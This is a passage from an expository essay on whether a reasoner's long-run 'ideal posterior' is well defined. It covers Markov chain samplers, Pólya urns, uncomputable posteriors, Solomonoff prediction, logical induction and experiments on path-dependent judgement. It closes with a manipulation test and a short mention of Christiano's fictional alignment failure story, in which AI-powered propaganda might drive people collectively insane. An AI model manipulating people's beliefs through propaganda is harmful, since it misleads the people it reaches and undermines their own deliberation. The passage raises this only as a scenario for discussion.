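Once we fix how the host schedules her thoughts, her long-run belief exists and is the same on every run. But the schedule determines what that belief is. This is a problem because how often she reconsiders whether Ann will come is hardly an opinion about whether Ann and Ben will both come.

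Beliefs like these are easy to acquire, because a person can learn on some occasions that Ann follows Ben and on others that Ben is unpredictable, without comparing the two lessons. Heckerman and colleagues let their networks learn each local belief separately because this takes little computation, and they accept that the results will usually be inconsistent. They mainly use the networks to predict which television programmes or web pages someone will like, which requires only the local beliefs and not the joint distribution. The host could also answer most everyday questions this way. If someone asks how likely Ben is to come given that Ann is coming, she can say 0.5, although her long-run samples under random updating would give 0.65.

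It is less clear how much harm a small inconsistency does. Heckerman and colleagues cite an argument by Reimar Hofmann that slight changes in the local beliefs produce only slight changes in the joint distribution. Takabatake and Akaho reply that a small change in a chain's transition probabilities can alter its stationary distribution substantially. For example, suppose the host thinks that each friend will come with probability 0.999 if the other comes, and will stay home with probability 0.999 if the other stays home. She then gives a probability of about 0.5 to both coming. If she lowers only the first figure to 0.996, that probability falls to about 0.2. Hofmann can still be right about small enough changes, but in this example they would have to be very small.

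Takabatake and Akaho prove a bound on how far the stationary distribution can be from a target when the local beliefs are slightly wrong. They measure distance by comparing the conditional beliefs that the two distributions imply, averaged over the variables. The host's two distributions are almost identical by that measure, so the bound gives little assurance about how likely both friends are to come.

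Incompatible beliefs are fairly easy to detect without a long run. In any joint distribution over two yes-or-no questions, the answer to each changes the odds on the other by the same factor. The host's odds on Ann coming are 4 to 1 if Ben comes and 1 to 4 if he doesn't, which differ by a factor of 16. But the host's odds on Ben coming are the same whether or not Ann comes, so no joint distribution fits these beliefs.

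### A chain that never settles

Local beliefs can also be fully consistent with each other and still not come from any joint distribution. Suppose a woman wants to know the arrival rate Y, in customers per hour, at a shop she has never visited, and the gap X, in hours, between one customer and the next. Given a rate y, she draws the gap from an exponential distribution with rate y, the usual model for random arrivals, which has mean 1/y. Given a gap x, she draws the arrival rate from an exponential distribution with rate x, which is what Bayes' rule gives if she starts out considering every order of magnitude of the arrival rate equally plausible.

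An exponential draw with rate y is a draw E with mean 1, divided by y. One round of her sampler therefore sets X = E/Y and then replaces Y with E′/X, where E′ is another draw of the same kind. Substituting the first equation into the second and taking logarithms gives

log Y(new) = log Y(old) + log E′ − log E

Swapping E and E′ reverses the sign of the change without affecting its probability, so a rise is as likely as a fall of the same size. This makes log Y a symmetric random walk, with nothing pulling it back towards any particular value. Each step has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the total change after a hundred rounds has a standard deviation of about 18. The arrival rate she imagines has by then typically changed by a factor of tens of millions.

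Suppose she starts at one customer an hour and tracks the share of rounds in which the rate is higher than that. This kind of share converges for the baker, but here it keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. After any long run, the walk has about a 41 per cent chance of having spent more than nine tenths of its time on one side of the starting value, and running it longer does not reduce that chance.

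Hobert and Casella (1996), in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling*, use this pair of exponential distributions to explain what goes wrong. The function exp(−xy) yields both of the woman's local beliefs, so they don't conflict as the host's do. But the function's total over all positive x and y is infinite, so no scaling can make it sum to 1. The chain keeps returning to ordinary values between long excursions towards zero and infinity, but the share of time it spends in any fixed range between those extremes shrinks to nothing.

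A sampler's output may show no sign that the posterior doesn't exist. Hobert and Casella simulated seven groups of five measurements and analysed them with a standard model, using a prior for which no posterior exists. They ran the sampler for 15,000 rounds so that any problem had time to appear, then plotted the next 1,000. The plots looked like ordinary posterior distributions. They also started a chain with one of its variances at 10⁻⁵⁰. After 20,000 rounds the variance was around 10⁻¹²², but by the end of a million rounds it had returned to an ordinary value. Other statisticians had already published estimates from samplers whose models had no posterior.

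The usual diagnostic tests don't help, because they assume that a chain will eventually converge and check only whether it has run for long enough. Hobert tried some tests designed to detect chains that never converge, and they worked mostly when the problem was already obvious. The dependable check is to show that the weights have a finite total. This is always true when a chain moves among finitely many hypotheses, as it does for the baker and for a doctor with 256 combinations of diseases.

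The woman could repair her chain by limiting the rates she considers, but her choice of limits would determine her beliefs. If she allows rates from 0.001 to 1,000 customers an hour, the probability of more than one customer an hour is 1/2, because three of the six tenfold intervals in that range lie above 1. If she allows rates from 0.001 to 10, it is 1/4. Evidence can also repair the chain. If she times a gap of half an hour between customers, her belief about the rate becomes an exponential distribution with a mean of two customers an hour, which needs no limits. So a person can have a definite posterior on some evidence without having a definite prior.

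### Thoughts that make themselves more likely

An idea often comes back more easily once someone has had it. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn, named after George Pólya. The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The reasoner draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball with the same letter. Every thought of A therefore makes the next thought of A more likely. Her probability for A is the share of A balls in the urn.

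This share converges on every run, but to a different number each time. In two draws, the probability of drawing A twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of drawing B twice is the same, so the probability of drawing one of each is also 1/3. A particular sequence of n draws with k A's has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/[k!(n − k)!] such sequences, so every count of A's from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The long-run share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

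If someone puts one extra A ball in the urn at the start, the average long-run share of A's rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the chance that A ends up with the larger share rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The average stays at 2/3 however long the process continues, because the probability that the next ball is an A equals the current share of A's. A later suggestion has much less effect. One extra A ball in an urn that already holds fifty of each would raise the average only to 51/101, or about 0.505. With the baker's original chain, by contrast, the effect of an early suggestion disappears.

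After k A's in n draws, the probability of drawing another A is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is the Bayesian sampler's formula with β = 1, and it also gives the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin of unknown bias after k heads in n tosses. This is good reasoning for real tosses, and two people who see different tosses should end up with different beliefs. The urn reasoner treats her own thoughts like coin tosses, although they give her no new evidence.

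How much this matters depends on what she does with her thoughts. Both letters keep coming up, so a reasoner who drops duplicates and compares the two explanations by prior and likelihood would reach the usual posterior. But if the chance of drawing a letter is proportional to the square of its number of balls, one letter eventually stops coming up, and which one depends on luck in the early draws. Weighing the evidence during the process can make the limit the same on every run, but it may be the wrong limit. Suppose she adds a ball every time she draws B, but only a quarter of the time when she draws A, because she finds A a quarter as plausible as B. The share of A falls to zero on every run, so she becomes certain of B instead of giving it a probability of 0.8.

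Detecting path dependence requires comparing separate runs, because within any one run the share settles down just as a well-behaved sampler's does. If the sampler is path-dependent, different runs settle on different shares. With a hundred independent draws from a fixed 50-50 distribution, the share of A has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, and quadrupling the number of draws halves it. With the urn, the standard deviation is 0.29 after a hundred draws, and more draws don't reduce it.

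### Samplers that change their own rules

The urn is a sampler that changes in response to its past draws. Statisticians build others on purpose, because a sampler that adjusts to its early draws can propose better moves later. These adaptive samplers can fail to converge to the target distribution even if every version of the rule would converge to it when used unchanged.

Suppose the baker has two moods. In the quick mood she follows her original chain, leaving A with probability 1 and B with probability 0.25. In the slow mood she makes each move a tenth as often, leaving A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.025. If she stays in one mood, her long-run share for A is 0.2, whichever mood it is. But if thinking about kneading puts her in the slow mood and thinking about yeast puts her in the quick one, she leaves A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.25, and her long-run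 share for A becomes 0.25/0.35 = 0.71.

Gareth Roberts and Jeffrey Rosenthal gave two conditions in 2007 that rule out such failures. As *Bayesian computation* (2015) explains in a review of the field, together they guarantee that an adaptive sampler converges to the correct target:

1. Diminishing adaptation: the amount by which the rule changes from one step to the next shrinks to zero.
2. Containment: if one froze the rule at its current version, the time it would then need to get close to the target does not grow without bound as the run goes on.

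The moody baker violates diminishing adaptation, because she switches between the same two rules forever. A baker who grows stubborn can violate containment instead. Suppose she divides both of her original chances of moving by n² at step n. Her rule changes less and less, and every version still has the right stationary distribution. But the chances of moving have a finite sum, so she moves only finitely many times. On some runs she eventually stays on A forever, and on others she stays on B.

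Containment is not strictly necessary. *Convergence of adaptive and interacting Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2012) discusses a two-state chain that converges without it because the adaptation is slow enough. The same happens with the baker if she divides her chances of moving by n instead of n². The probability that she is thinking about A at step n then approaches 0.2. However, she stays with each explanation for longer and longer stretches, so her running average, the share of her time spent on A, never settles.

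One can detect this kind of failure by freezing the rule at some point in the run and comparing the long-run results of the frozen and changing versions. For the moody baker, the frozen versions lead to 0.2 and the changing one to 0.71. Proving that a sampler meets the conditions is harder, and *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) is a recent attempt to make them easier to verify. In people, diminishing adaptation is plausible when someone has a settled way of thinking about a familiar kind of problem, but much less so when her patience depends on which explanation she is considering.

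### A posterior that no program can compute

A sampler may also have trouble when nothing is wrong with the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, construct a case in which a program can generate the data but no program can compute the posterior. They use the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program.

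They number all computer programs and generate a number X between 0 and 1 as follows:

1. Pick a program at random, taking program 0 with probability 4/5, program 1 with probability 4/25, and so on, with each probability a fifth of the one before.
2. Run the program one step at a time, and at each step toss a fair coin for the next binary digit of X.
3. If the program stops, use a biased coin for the digit at that step, making it 0 with probability 2/3. Then go back to the fair coin for all later digits.

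Anyone can carry out these steps for as many digits as she likes. But to infer which program produced a given X, she has to compare the likelihood of X under each program. Divided by the likelihood of X under fair tosses alone, this is 1 for a program that never stops. For a program that stops, the ratio is 4/3 if the digit at the step where it stops is 0, and 2/3 if that digit is 1. So to calculate the likelihoods exactly, she must know which programs stop.

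The denominator of Bayes' rule, which adds up prior times likelihood over every program, contains all of this information. Multiplying the likelihoods by 3 gives 3, 4 and 2, and each prior is a fifth of the previous one. The denominator is therefore, apart from a constant factor, a number in base 5 with one digit for each program, where a digit of 3 means that the program never halts. A method for computing the denominator to any desired accuracy would solve the halting problem. Ackerman and colleagues prove that no program can compute the posterior correctly on any set of observations with total probability above 5/6.

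The reasoner's ideal posterior is still well defined, and unlimited computation lets her approach it. She could run the first thousand programs for a thousand steps each, treat those still running as if they would never stop, and compute a posterior. She could then do the same with a million, and so on. She will eventually run every program that stops for long enough to see it stop, so her beliefs converge to the true posterior on every run. However, no general method could tell her or anyone else when an approximation is good enough. Suppose program 0 is still running after a million steps and the other programs never stop. She gives program 0 a probability of 0.80, but if it stops at the next step, the probability rises to 0.84 or falls to 0.73.

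The construction also requires evidence of a kind that people never have, a number known to infinitely many exact digits. Ackerman and colleagues show that conditioning is computable in several more ordinary situations, provided that the model itself is computable:

- The evidence takes one of a discrete set of values, each with positive probability. A flat loaf is evidence of this kind, and so are the first twenty digits of X.
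- The evidence is continuous, but its probability density given each hypothesis is bounded and computable.
- The evidence is a measurement with independent random error, and the error has a bounded, computable density.

Another result, by Freer and Roy, applies to exchangeable sequences, like the loaves in the restaurant process. Someone who wants to rule out this failure should therefore look at the evidence and the model, since a long period of stable beliefs doesn't prove that the failure is absent. In everyday cases it is the least worrying of the failures.

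### Limits that depend on the choice of procedure

Some theorists have tried to define an ideal reasoner without starting from any person's prior. Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that a reasoner predicting a sequence of binary digits should give more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. A program of ℓ binary digits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to the probability of the sequences it outputs, so each extra digit halves its weight. This prior gives some weight to every pattern a computer can generate, and it looks like a natural candidate for the ideal that a reasoner with unlimited computation should approach.

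The length of a program depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language a program that prints zeros forever has 10 binary digits, and a program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever has 14. The first gets 2⁴ = 16 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, a reasoner who had seen ten zeros would expect another zero with probability 16/17, or about 0.94. In a language that reversed the two lengths, the probability would be about 0.06.

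Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of language and that it is uncomputable. Defenders of his approach have a reply to each objection, but Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the replies undermine each other. The first reply is that reasoners who use different languages will almost surely come to agree as they see more data, because their priors give positive probability to all the same possibilities. The second is that a real reasoner can use a computable approximation. But Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, which can be built by choosing, at each step, the digit that is less likely under the prior. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. More data may even drive them towards complete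 disagreement.

The convergence reply fails much sooner for the baker, because it concerns reasoners who see more and more data. She has one flat loaf, and only her computation grows. If two languages give her different posteriors, those posteriors will still differ however long she thinks.

Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only tools for reporting probabilities that really follow Solomonoff's prior. He replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear how an uncomputable one could be the agent's own. The halting example suggests that this may be too strict, because a finite procedure that runs more programs for longer can have an uncomputable limit even though an ordinary computer could carry out every stage. If someone really reasoned by such a procedure, there would be a good case for calling the limit theirs.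 But the procedure would have to include a particular language, and assuming unlimited computation does not determine which one.

Logical induction bears more directly on how further thinking changes belief, because its reasoner can improve without new data. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner who assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements while a separate process gradually proves theorems. The paper treats her probabilities as market prices for shares that pay 1 if the statement is true. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices allow no efficiently computable trading strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

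Her beliefs about every statement therefore converge. If a statement's price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy it at the low price and sell it at the high one, which the definition forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limit is coherent, meaning that it obeys the laws of probability. It gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the limit is also non-dogmatic, so it does not become certain about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

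This is a strong answer to the worry that more thought might leave someone's beliefs fluctuating forever, but the limit depends on the inductor. Many different algorithms satisfy the definition, and all of them must eventually agree about the millionth digit of π because a finite calculation settles it. They can still disagree in the limit about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. One inductor could settle at 0.3 and another at 0.6, and no trading strategy could exploit either. The baker's question is more like the continuum hypothesis, because no proof from what she knows will establish whether the yeast was dead. If she reasoned like a logical inductor, she would reach a definite probability, but its value would depend on which inductor she was.

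## Judging from experiments which case people fall under

Experimenters can't observe a person's answers in the limit, because no one can think forever. But they can give groups of people the same evidence, start each group at a different hypothesis, and check whether the groups' answers converge as they think longer. The gap between the groups should shrink towards zero if people are sampling from one fixed posterior, whereas part of it should remain if their thinking is path-dependent.

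### Examples that raise or lower a judgement

Dasgupta and colleagues tested their Markov chain model with a guessing game. A friend looks at a photograph and names one object in it, such as a table. The player estimates the probability that the photograph also contains an object beginning with C. The question has three versions. One gives no examples, one reads "a chair, a computer, a curtain or any other object beginning with C", and one gives a cannon, a cow and a canoe as the examples instead. All three cover the same set of objects, so a player who reported a single posterior would give the same answer to each.

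In the first experiment, 59 people answered nine questions of this kind, with 20 seconds for each. Compared with the plain question, typical examples raised their estimates (t(58) = 4.53) and atypical examples lowered them (t(58) = −4.97). Both shifts were about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the within-person differences. In the model, a chain that starts at a cannon soon leaves for objects beginning with other letters, which lowers the estimate, as in the stomach cancer simulation. A chain that starts at a chair tends to stay there or return, which raises the estimate.

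The second experiment, with 180 people, used the same examples in different scenes. A crosswalk is typical of a photograph with a road but not of one with a sink, while the reverse is true of a coffee maker. Atypical examples again lowered the estimates, but typical ones did not reliably raise them. The effect of an example depended on the scene, so it cannot come only from how easily the word itself comes to mind.

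The other two experiments tested whether the effects grow when people have fewer resources for sampling. In the third, 62 people had five seconds per question and earned more for answering quickly. Both effects appeared again. The raising effect was larger in fast answers than in slow ones, but the lowering effect did not differ reliably between them. In the fourth, 69 people had to remember three digits while they answered. The lowering effect was larger than in the first experiment, but the raising effect was not.

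Each manipulation therefore strengthened only one of the two effects, and it was a different effect each time. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that this only partly confirms their prediction. Even the positive results are weaker than they look. People chose when to answer fast, so the questions they answered fast may have differed from the rest in other ways. The comparison between the first and fourth experiments has 58 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people in the first. This suggests that the test treated the fourth experiment's average as exact, which would overstate the certainty of the difference.

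### Why fading would matter

The baker's starting point shifts her average judgement by about 0.8/N after N samples, so its effect fades. In the urn, where having a thought makes it more likely to recur, an extra ball at the start has a lasting effect. If the effect of wording in an experiment keeps shrinking towards zero, that would favour a fixed target over path dependence. If it levels off above zero, path dependence would be the better explanation.

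The four experiments cover too small a range of budgets to show which case people fall under. In the best-fitting versions of the model, people drew 230 samples in the first two experiments, 170 with the five-second limit and 110 with the digits to remember. Cutting the time limit by three quarters reduced the estimated number of samples by only about a quarter, and the largest estimated budget was only about twice the smallest. The estimates are also rough, because the researchers let the assumed number of hidden objects vary too, and that number fell from six to three to two. The model converges by construction, so a good fit at these budgets is not evidence that people would converge at larger ones.

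The evidence for a fixed target is stronger when people have all the hypotheses in front of them. Dasgupta and colleagues cite many studies in which people came close to the Bayesian answer under these conditions. They also discuss Derek Koehler's work on a related bias, in which people give a hypothesis a lower probability if they thought of it themselves than if someone else presents it. When Koehler specified all the alternatives, drawing attention to particular hypotheses no longer raised their judged probability. A Markov chain behaves like this when there are only a few hypotheses, because it can visit each one many times wherever it starts.

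Averages across people are much less informative. Dasgupta and colleagues note that probability estimates roughly match the Bayesian ideal when averaged over many people or long periods. But a large group of urn reasoners would also average one half, although each would settle on a different number. When Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had individuals guess the same quantity more than once, averaging one person's guesses reduced the error, but less than averaging guesses from different people. Either a chain that resumes where it last stopped or a permanent bias from a person's first thoughts would produce this pattern.

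### Answers that carry over to later questions

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (2017), Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues asked 84 people two questions in a row about the same photograph. The first question used one of the three wordings. The second never listed examples and covered a larger set, such as objects beginning with C or R. Atypical examples in the first question also lowered answers to the second (t(77) = −5.08), although the evidence was the same. Typical examples had no reliable effect on the second answer.

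The researchers compare two explanations. A person might keep her samples from the first question and pool them with new ones, or she might keep only her first answer and add it to a fresh estimate for R. Suppose the photograph hides a single object, which begins with C with probability 0.30 and with R with probability 0.20. The cannon and the cow lead her to put C at only 0.20. If she keeps that answer, even a perfect estimate for R brings her total to 0.40 instead of 0.50, so further thought about R can't correct the error. If she pools her samples, the error shrinks as she adds new ones. With 100 old samples, 40 of them on C or R, and 900 new ones, 450 of them on C or R, she reports 490/1,000 = 0.49.

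In a second experiment, 80 people had to remember digits during either the first question or the second. The two explanations predict different effects of this extra load, and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people keep the answer and not the samples. If so, people's judgements can be path-dependent even when they sample correctly. The player's ideal posterior then depends on the extension rule. She ends at 0.40 if extra computation goes only to her present question, and at 0.50 if it also goes to the earlier question she relied on.

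People seem to reuse earlier answers selectively. In the three experiments of *Remembrance of Inferences Past*, earlier questions influenced later answers only when the questions were related. This selectivity makes reuse a sensible way to save effort, but it does not prevent bias when the questions are related, as they usually are when someone thinks about a single topic for a long time.

### Concepts that depend on the order of examples

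History has a larger effect when people have to construct a hypothesis from parts. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (Zhao, Lucas and Bramley, 2023), people watched an animated egg change the length of a stick by touching it. The rule was to multiply the number of segments in the stick by the number of stripes on the egg, then subtract the number of spots. People saw three examples, wrote down a guess and predicted eight new cases, then did the same with three more examples. One group began with simple examples that involved only stripes. Another saw the same six examples with the two halves swapped. Every example stayed on the screen until the end.

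Both groups therefore finished with identical evidence. Yet the people who began with the simple examples made correct predictions 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.6 per cent for those who began with the hard ones. Random guessing would give 5.9 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent of the first group described the correct rule, compared with 6 per cent of the second. These figures combine two experiments, with 107 people in the first group and 117 in the second. After the hard examples, 89 per cent of the second group wrote a complicated guess, and half of them kept it or made it more elaborate after seeing the simple examples.

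In the researchers' model, a learner stores useful pieces of earlier concepts in a library and reuses them as if they were basic ideas. As a made-up example, suppose she builds rules by choosing from ten equally likely parts. The full rule takes five choices (minus, times, stripes, segments and spots), so its prior is 1/10⁵, or one in 100,000. If she has already stored "stripes times segments" as an eleventh part, the rule takes only three choices and its prior is 1/11³, or one in 1,331. This makes the rule about 75 times more probable because of what she happened to work out first. Zhao and colleagues stress that two learners can start with the same priors and way of learning and still understand the same evidence differently.

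It is less clear that they would continue to differ with unlimited time. The model samples concepts and libraries together, and an exact sampler of this kind would eventually revise the library, and its results would stop depending on the order of the examples. The order matters in the model because the learner searches briefly and keeps what she has stored. The task took people about ten minutes, and writing down an early guess may have committed them to it more firmly than ordinary thinking would.

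The version of the model that best fits people's predictions also lets them go back over the examples. It gives weight θ to the order in which they saw the two halves and 1 − θ to the reverse. If learning in one order leads to accuracy a and in the other to accuracy b, the two groups reach accuracies of θa + (1 − θ)b and θb + (1 − θ)a, which differ by (2θ − 1)(a − b). With θ = 0.8, 60 per cent of the original difference remains, and with θ = 0.5, which weights both orders equally, the order effect disappears.

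Zhao and colleagues describe, as one alternative, a Bayesian model with a fixed set of parts. It fails to reproduce the order effect because it usually finds the correct rule once it has all the data. They do not describe as an alternative a slow chain that has a fixed prior and starts from the learner's first guess. Such a chain could also get stuck on a complicated guess for ten minutes, but it would eventually leave that guess.

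Some preferences that people brought to the task were harder to change. A third group saw examples that fitted two equally complex rules, one subtracting the spots after multiplying and one before. About a quarter of them described the first rule, and only one person described the second. In two further experiments with 240 people, the researchers reversed the halves, expecting the second rule to become more popular. The share describing the first rule fell from 25.4 to 8.7 per cent, but only five people switched to the second. People seem to prefer to add or subtract finished pieces, whatever order they learn them in. One would expect a prior to be stable in this way.

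In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to everything a person believes about how the world works. They argue that people improve their world models by making small random changes and keeping the ones that help, much as natural selection does with genes. They think conceptual change is path-dependent, like biological evolution. In their view, people can form prior expectations only about ideas they have already developed. If they are right, the baker has no prior for old flour before she thinks of it. The fourth demand on an ideal posterior, that facts about the person fix it, is then not met for genuinely new ideas.

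However, one of the mechanisms they propose is a Markov chain that edits concepts piece by piece. With a fixed grammar, such a chain has a fixed target even though each step is small, but it may take a very long time to converge. Suppose a person can reach a better theory only through a hybrid that is a billion times less probable than her present one. Even if she considers the hybrid once a second, she will accept it only about once every 32 years. No experiment could distinguish her from someone whose early ideas had permanently determined what they believe.

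### Questions that divide the possibilities differently

A question can also influence a judgement by suggesting how to divide the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compare two questions about next week's weather. "What is the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day?" suggests two cases, Sunday hotter or not, and so a starting probability of 1/2. "What is the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday?" suggests seven cases and a starting probability of 1/7. The event is the same, but people's judgements lean towards the starting value that the wording suggests.

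Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the work with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in several of the original scenarios, but it was weaker. FORRT, which keeps an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed, and Ding and Feldman describe the effect as more dependent on context than they had expected. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a range instead of a single number, and the lower and upper ends of their ranges also depended on the partition.

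Whether the two wordings lead to the same ideal posterior depends on where the partition enters the reasoning. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start with equal probabilities for all the cases and then adjust too little for what they know. If more thought means more adjustment, the two wordings should eventually lead to the same answer. But the equal probabilities might instead be the person's actual prior. Suppose that a forecast is twice as probable if Sunday is the hottest day as otherwise. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/2 for Sunday ends at 2/3, and someone who starts at 1/7 ends at 2/(2 + 6) = 1/4. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, so more computation will not make their answers agree.

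A person who saw both questions side by side would probably notice that they are about the same event and settle on 1/7 as the better starting point, because the days of the week are an obvious way to divide the possibilities. There is no obvious way to divide the possible causes of the yellow leaves on the gardener's tomatoes, since she could count viruses as one cause or as twenty. Experiments with familiar partitions may therefore make people's priors look more settled than they are in the hardest cases.

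### A new model for each question

All of this assumes that a person has one model that her questions are about. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people instead build a small model for each situation and reason within it. Their computer version combines a language model, a system trained to continue text, with probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices and so define a probability for every outcome. Given a description of a sports tournament, it works in four steps:

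1. Translate the results and the questions into code, leaving gaps for concepts that still need definitions.
2. Write eight versions of the relevant background knowledge, such as "stronger athletes tend to row faster", each with a list of what depends on what, and keep the version that the language model scores highest.
3. Turn that version into a complete probabilistic program.
4. Run the program many times, throw away the runs that contradict the known results, and read the answers off the rest.

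The researchers compared this system with people in three experiments on tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. People judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried or how well they had shot, and who would win the next match. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed explanations of how each sport worked. In the second, 80 people read short explanations and had to fill in the missing details themselves. In the third, 20 people judged matches that included extra remarks invented by another 20 people, such as that an athlete had pulled a muscle or taken an energy drink.

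The system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. Its answers were closer to people's than those the same language model gave directly, most clearly in the third experiment, though not in biathlon. This is good evidence that people's answers within one situation are consistent with one another, as they would be if they came from a single probabilistic model. The evidence for how people build such models is weaker, because the human answers were noisy, the third experiment was small, and the system relied heavily on the researchers' example programs. It could not represent an injury as affecting only later matches until they supplied an example of events in order.

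Wong and colleagues describe the small model as an approximation to what a person would conclude from everything she knows. They write this ideal as P(A | τ, K), where A is the answer, τ the problem and K her background knowledge. If K came with one overall prior, the ideal posterior would be well defined and each small model would approximate it. But the experiments compare people only with the small models. The system never computes the ideal posterior, and nothing in it ensures that the models it builds for different questions agree.

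The programs it wrote show how they can differ. In one, an athlete's effort does not depend on strength, while in another, strong athletes are much less likely to slack. Suppose a woman reads about a strong athlete who lost, and such a loss has probability 0.9 if he made little effort and 0.1 otherwise. If her model gives low effort a prior of 0.2 regardless of strength, the posterior is 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. If it gives low effort a prior of 0.05 for strong athletes, the posterior is 0.045/0.14 = 0.32. Each model has a definite posterior, and drawing more samples brings her estimate closer to the posterior of whichever model she uses.

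If she has a stable tendency to build each model half the time, there are at least two ways to extend her reasoning. She could keep building new models and average their answers, which gives 0.51. Or she could treat the two models as hypotheses with equal priors and use the loss as evidence between them. The first model made the loss more probable, so it gains weight, giving (0.18 + 0.045)/(0.26 + 0.14) = 0.56. The second method is better Bayesian reasoning, but it treats her chance of building a model as that model's prior plausibility, and the two can differ, just as q(h) and p(h) do. Wong and colleagues give each simulated participant a single model per situation and leave the use of several for future work.

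An experimenter could test for a shared prior by asking the same people about effort in several stories, only some of which mention injuries or equipment. If the people have one prior, a single joint distribution should fit all their answers after accounting for what each story adds. If they build a new model for each story, their answers should be consistent within a story but inconsistent between stories. Wong and colleagues asked eight related questions about each tournament, which tests only for consistency within a story.

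### An experiment that would separate the two pictures

None of these studies had people think for a long time from different starting points with the evidence held constant. The photograph experiments held the evidence constant but allowed at most 20 seconds per question. The egg experiment lasted longer, but it varied the order of the evidence, not the hypothesis people started from.

A suitable experiment could give people an invented mystery whose clues make two explanations about equally plausible. The set of clues would be fixed and stay visible throughout. An unfamiliar subject would reduce the chance that people recall relevant facts while they think, which would amount to new evidence. Each participant would watch a coin toss decide which explanation she considers first, so that she has no reason to treat the order as a hint. Different people would think for one, four or sixteen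 minutes, or about an hour. Each would answer only once, because people may reuse an earlier answer instead of thinking again.

Suppose the two starting points produce a gap of 16 percentage points after one minute, and the number of samples, N, grows in proportion to time. If the target is fixed and the gap shrinks as 1/N, the gap should nearly vanish within an hour. If 10 of the 16 points are permanent, it should level off near 10 points.

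| Thinking time | Gap with a fixed target | Gap if 10 points are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 16 | 16 |
| 4 minutes | 4 | 11.5 |
| 16 minutes | 1 | 10.4 |
| 64 minutes | 0.25 | 10.1 |

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 100 people per starting point would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point gap at any one duration. The same chance of detecting a 5-point gap would require about 400 people per starting point.

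A gap that levels off could also mean that people stopped thinking after five minutes. The experimenter would need evidence that they kept thinking, such as a running list of considerations, and should compare only groups that kept adding to it. A gap of zero would not rule out path dependence that comes from chance instead of the starting point, as in an urn with one ball of each kind. To detect that, each participant could work through two mysteries with the same structure and different details. Her two answers should move closer together as she spends more time on each if they come from one posterior, but the difference should stop shrinking if chance in her early thoughts settles the outcome.

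After recording each answer, the experimenter could show everyone all the explanations that any participant had thought of and ask for a second judgement. If the gap between their answers then closed, the starting point had mostly affected which explanations came to mind. If it stayed open, the starting point had affected how people weighed the explanations.

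## Using an ideal posterior in a test for manipulation

Some tests for manipulation assume that a person's beliefs would converge to one answer if she thought for long enough. They build on the common intuition that a manipulator leads someone away from what she would conclude by thinking the matter through.

### The benchmark criterion

Write b₀ for a person's probability for some claim before she receives a message, b₁ for her probability afterwards, and b* for her ideal posterior. The benchmark criterion uses the change in her distance from the ideal:

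D = |b₁ − b*| − |b₀ − b*|

If D is positive, the message has moved her further from her ideal posterior, which counts against the speaker. If D is negative, the message has helped her by moving her closer. With more than two hypotheses, each distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all of them.

The sign of D depends only on which of the two beliefs is closer to b*. An investigator therefore needs to know only which side of the midpoint between b₀ and b₁ the ideal posterior falls on, not its exact value.

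The choice of distance measure can also matter, especially for beliefs near certainty. Suppose the ideal is 0.20 and a message raises someone's belief from 0.02 to 0.45. Her distance from the ideal grows from 0.18 to 0.25, so the message counts against the speaker. But her odds were about twelve times too low before the message and about three times too high after it, so measured by odds, the message moved her closer to the ideal.

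If the message contains evidence, b* has to be the posterior after that evidence. When a neighbour truthfully tells the baker that her yeast had expired, her ideal posterior gives more probability to the yeast being dead, and her actual belief should too.

The criterion also leaves out how the speaker achieved the effect. A salesman passes if his lies happen to move his customer towards her ideal posterior, while a well-meaning friend who confuses her fails. A positive D is therefore at most one sign of manipulation.

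### Christiano and Dai on idealized deliberation

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a fictional society that hands more and more of its affairs to machine-learning systems that nobody understands. In the discussion of the story, Wei Dai asked what would stop people in that world from going collectively insane under AI-powered propaganda. Christiano answered that automated systems would read most messages first and warn the recipient about their intended effect.

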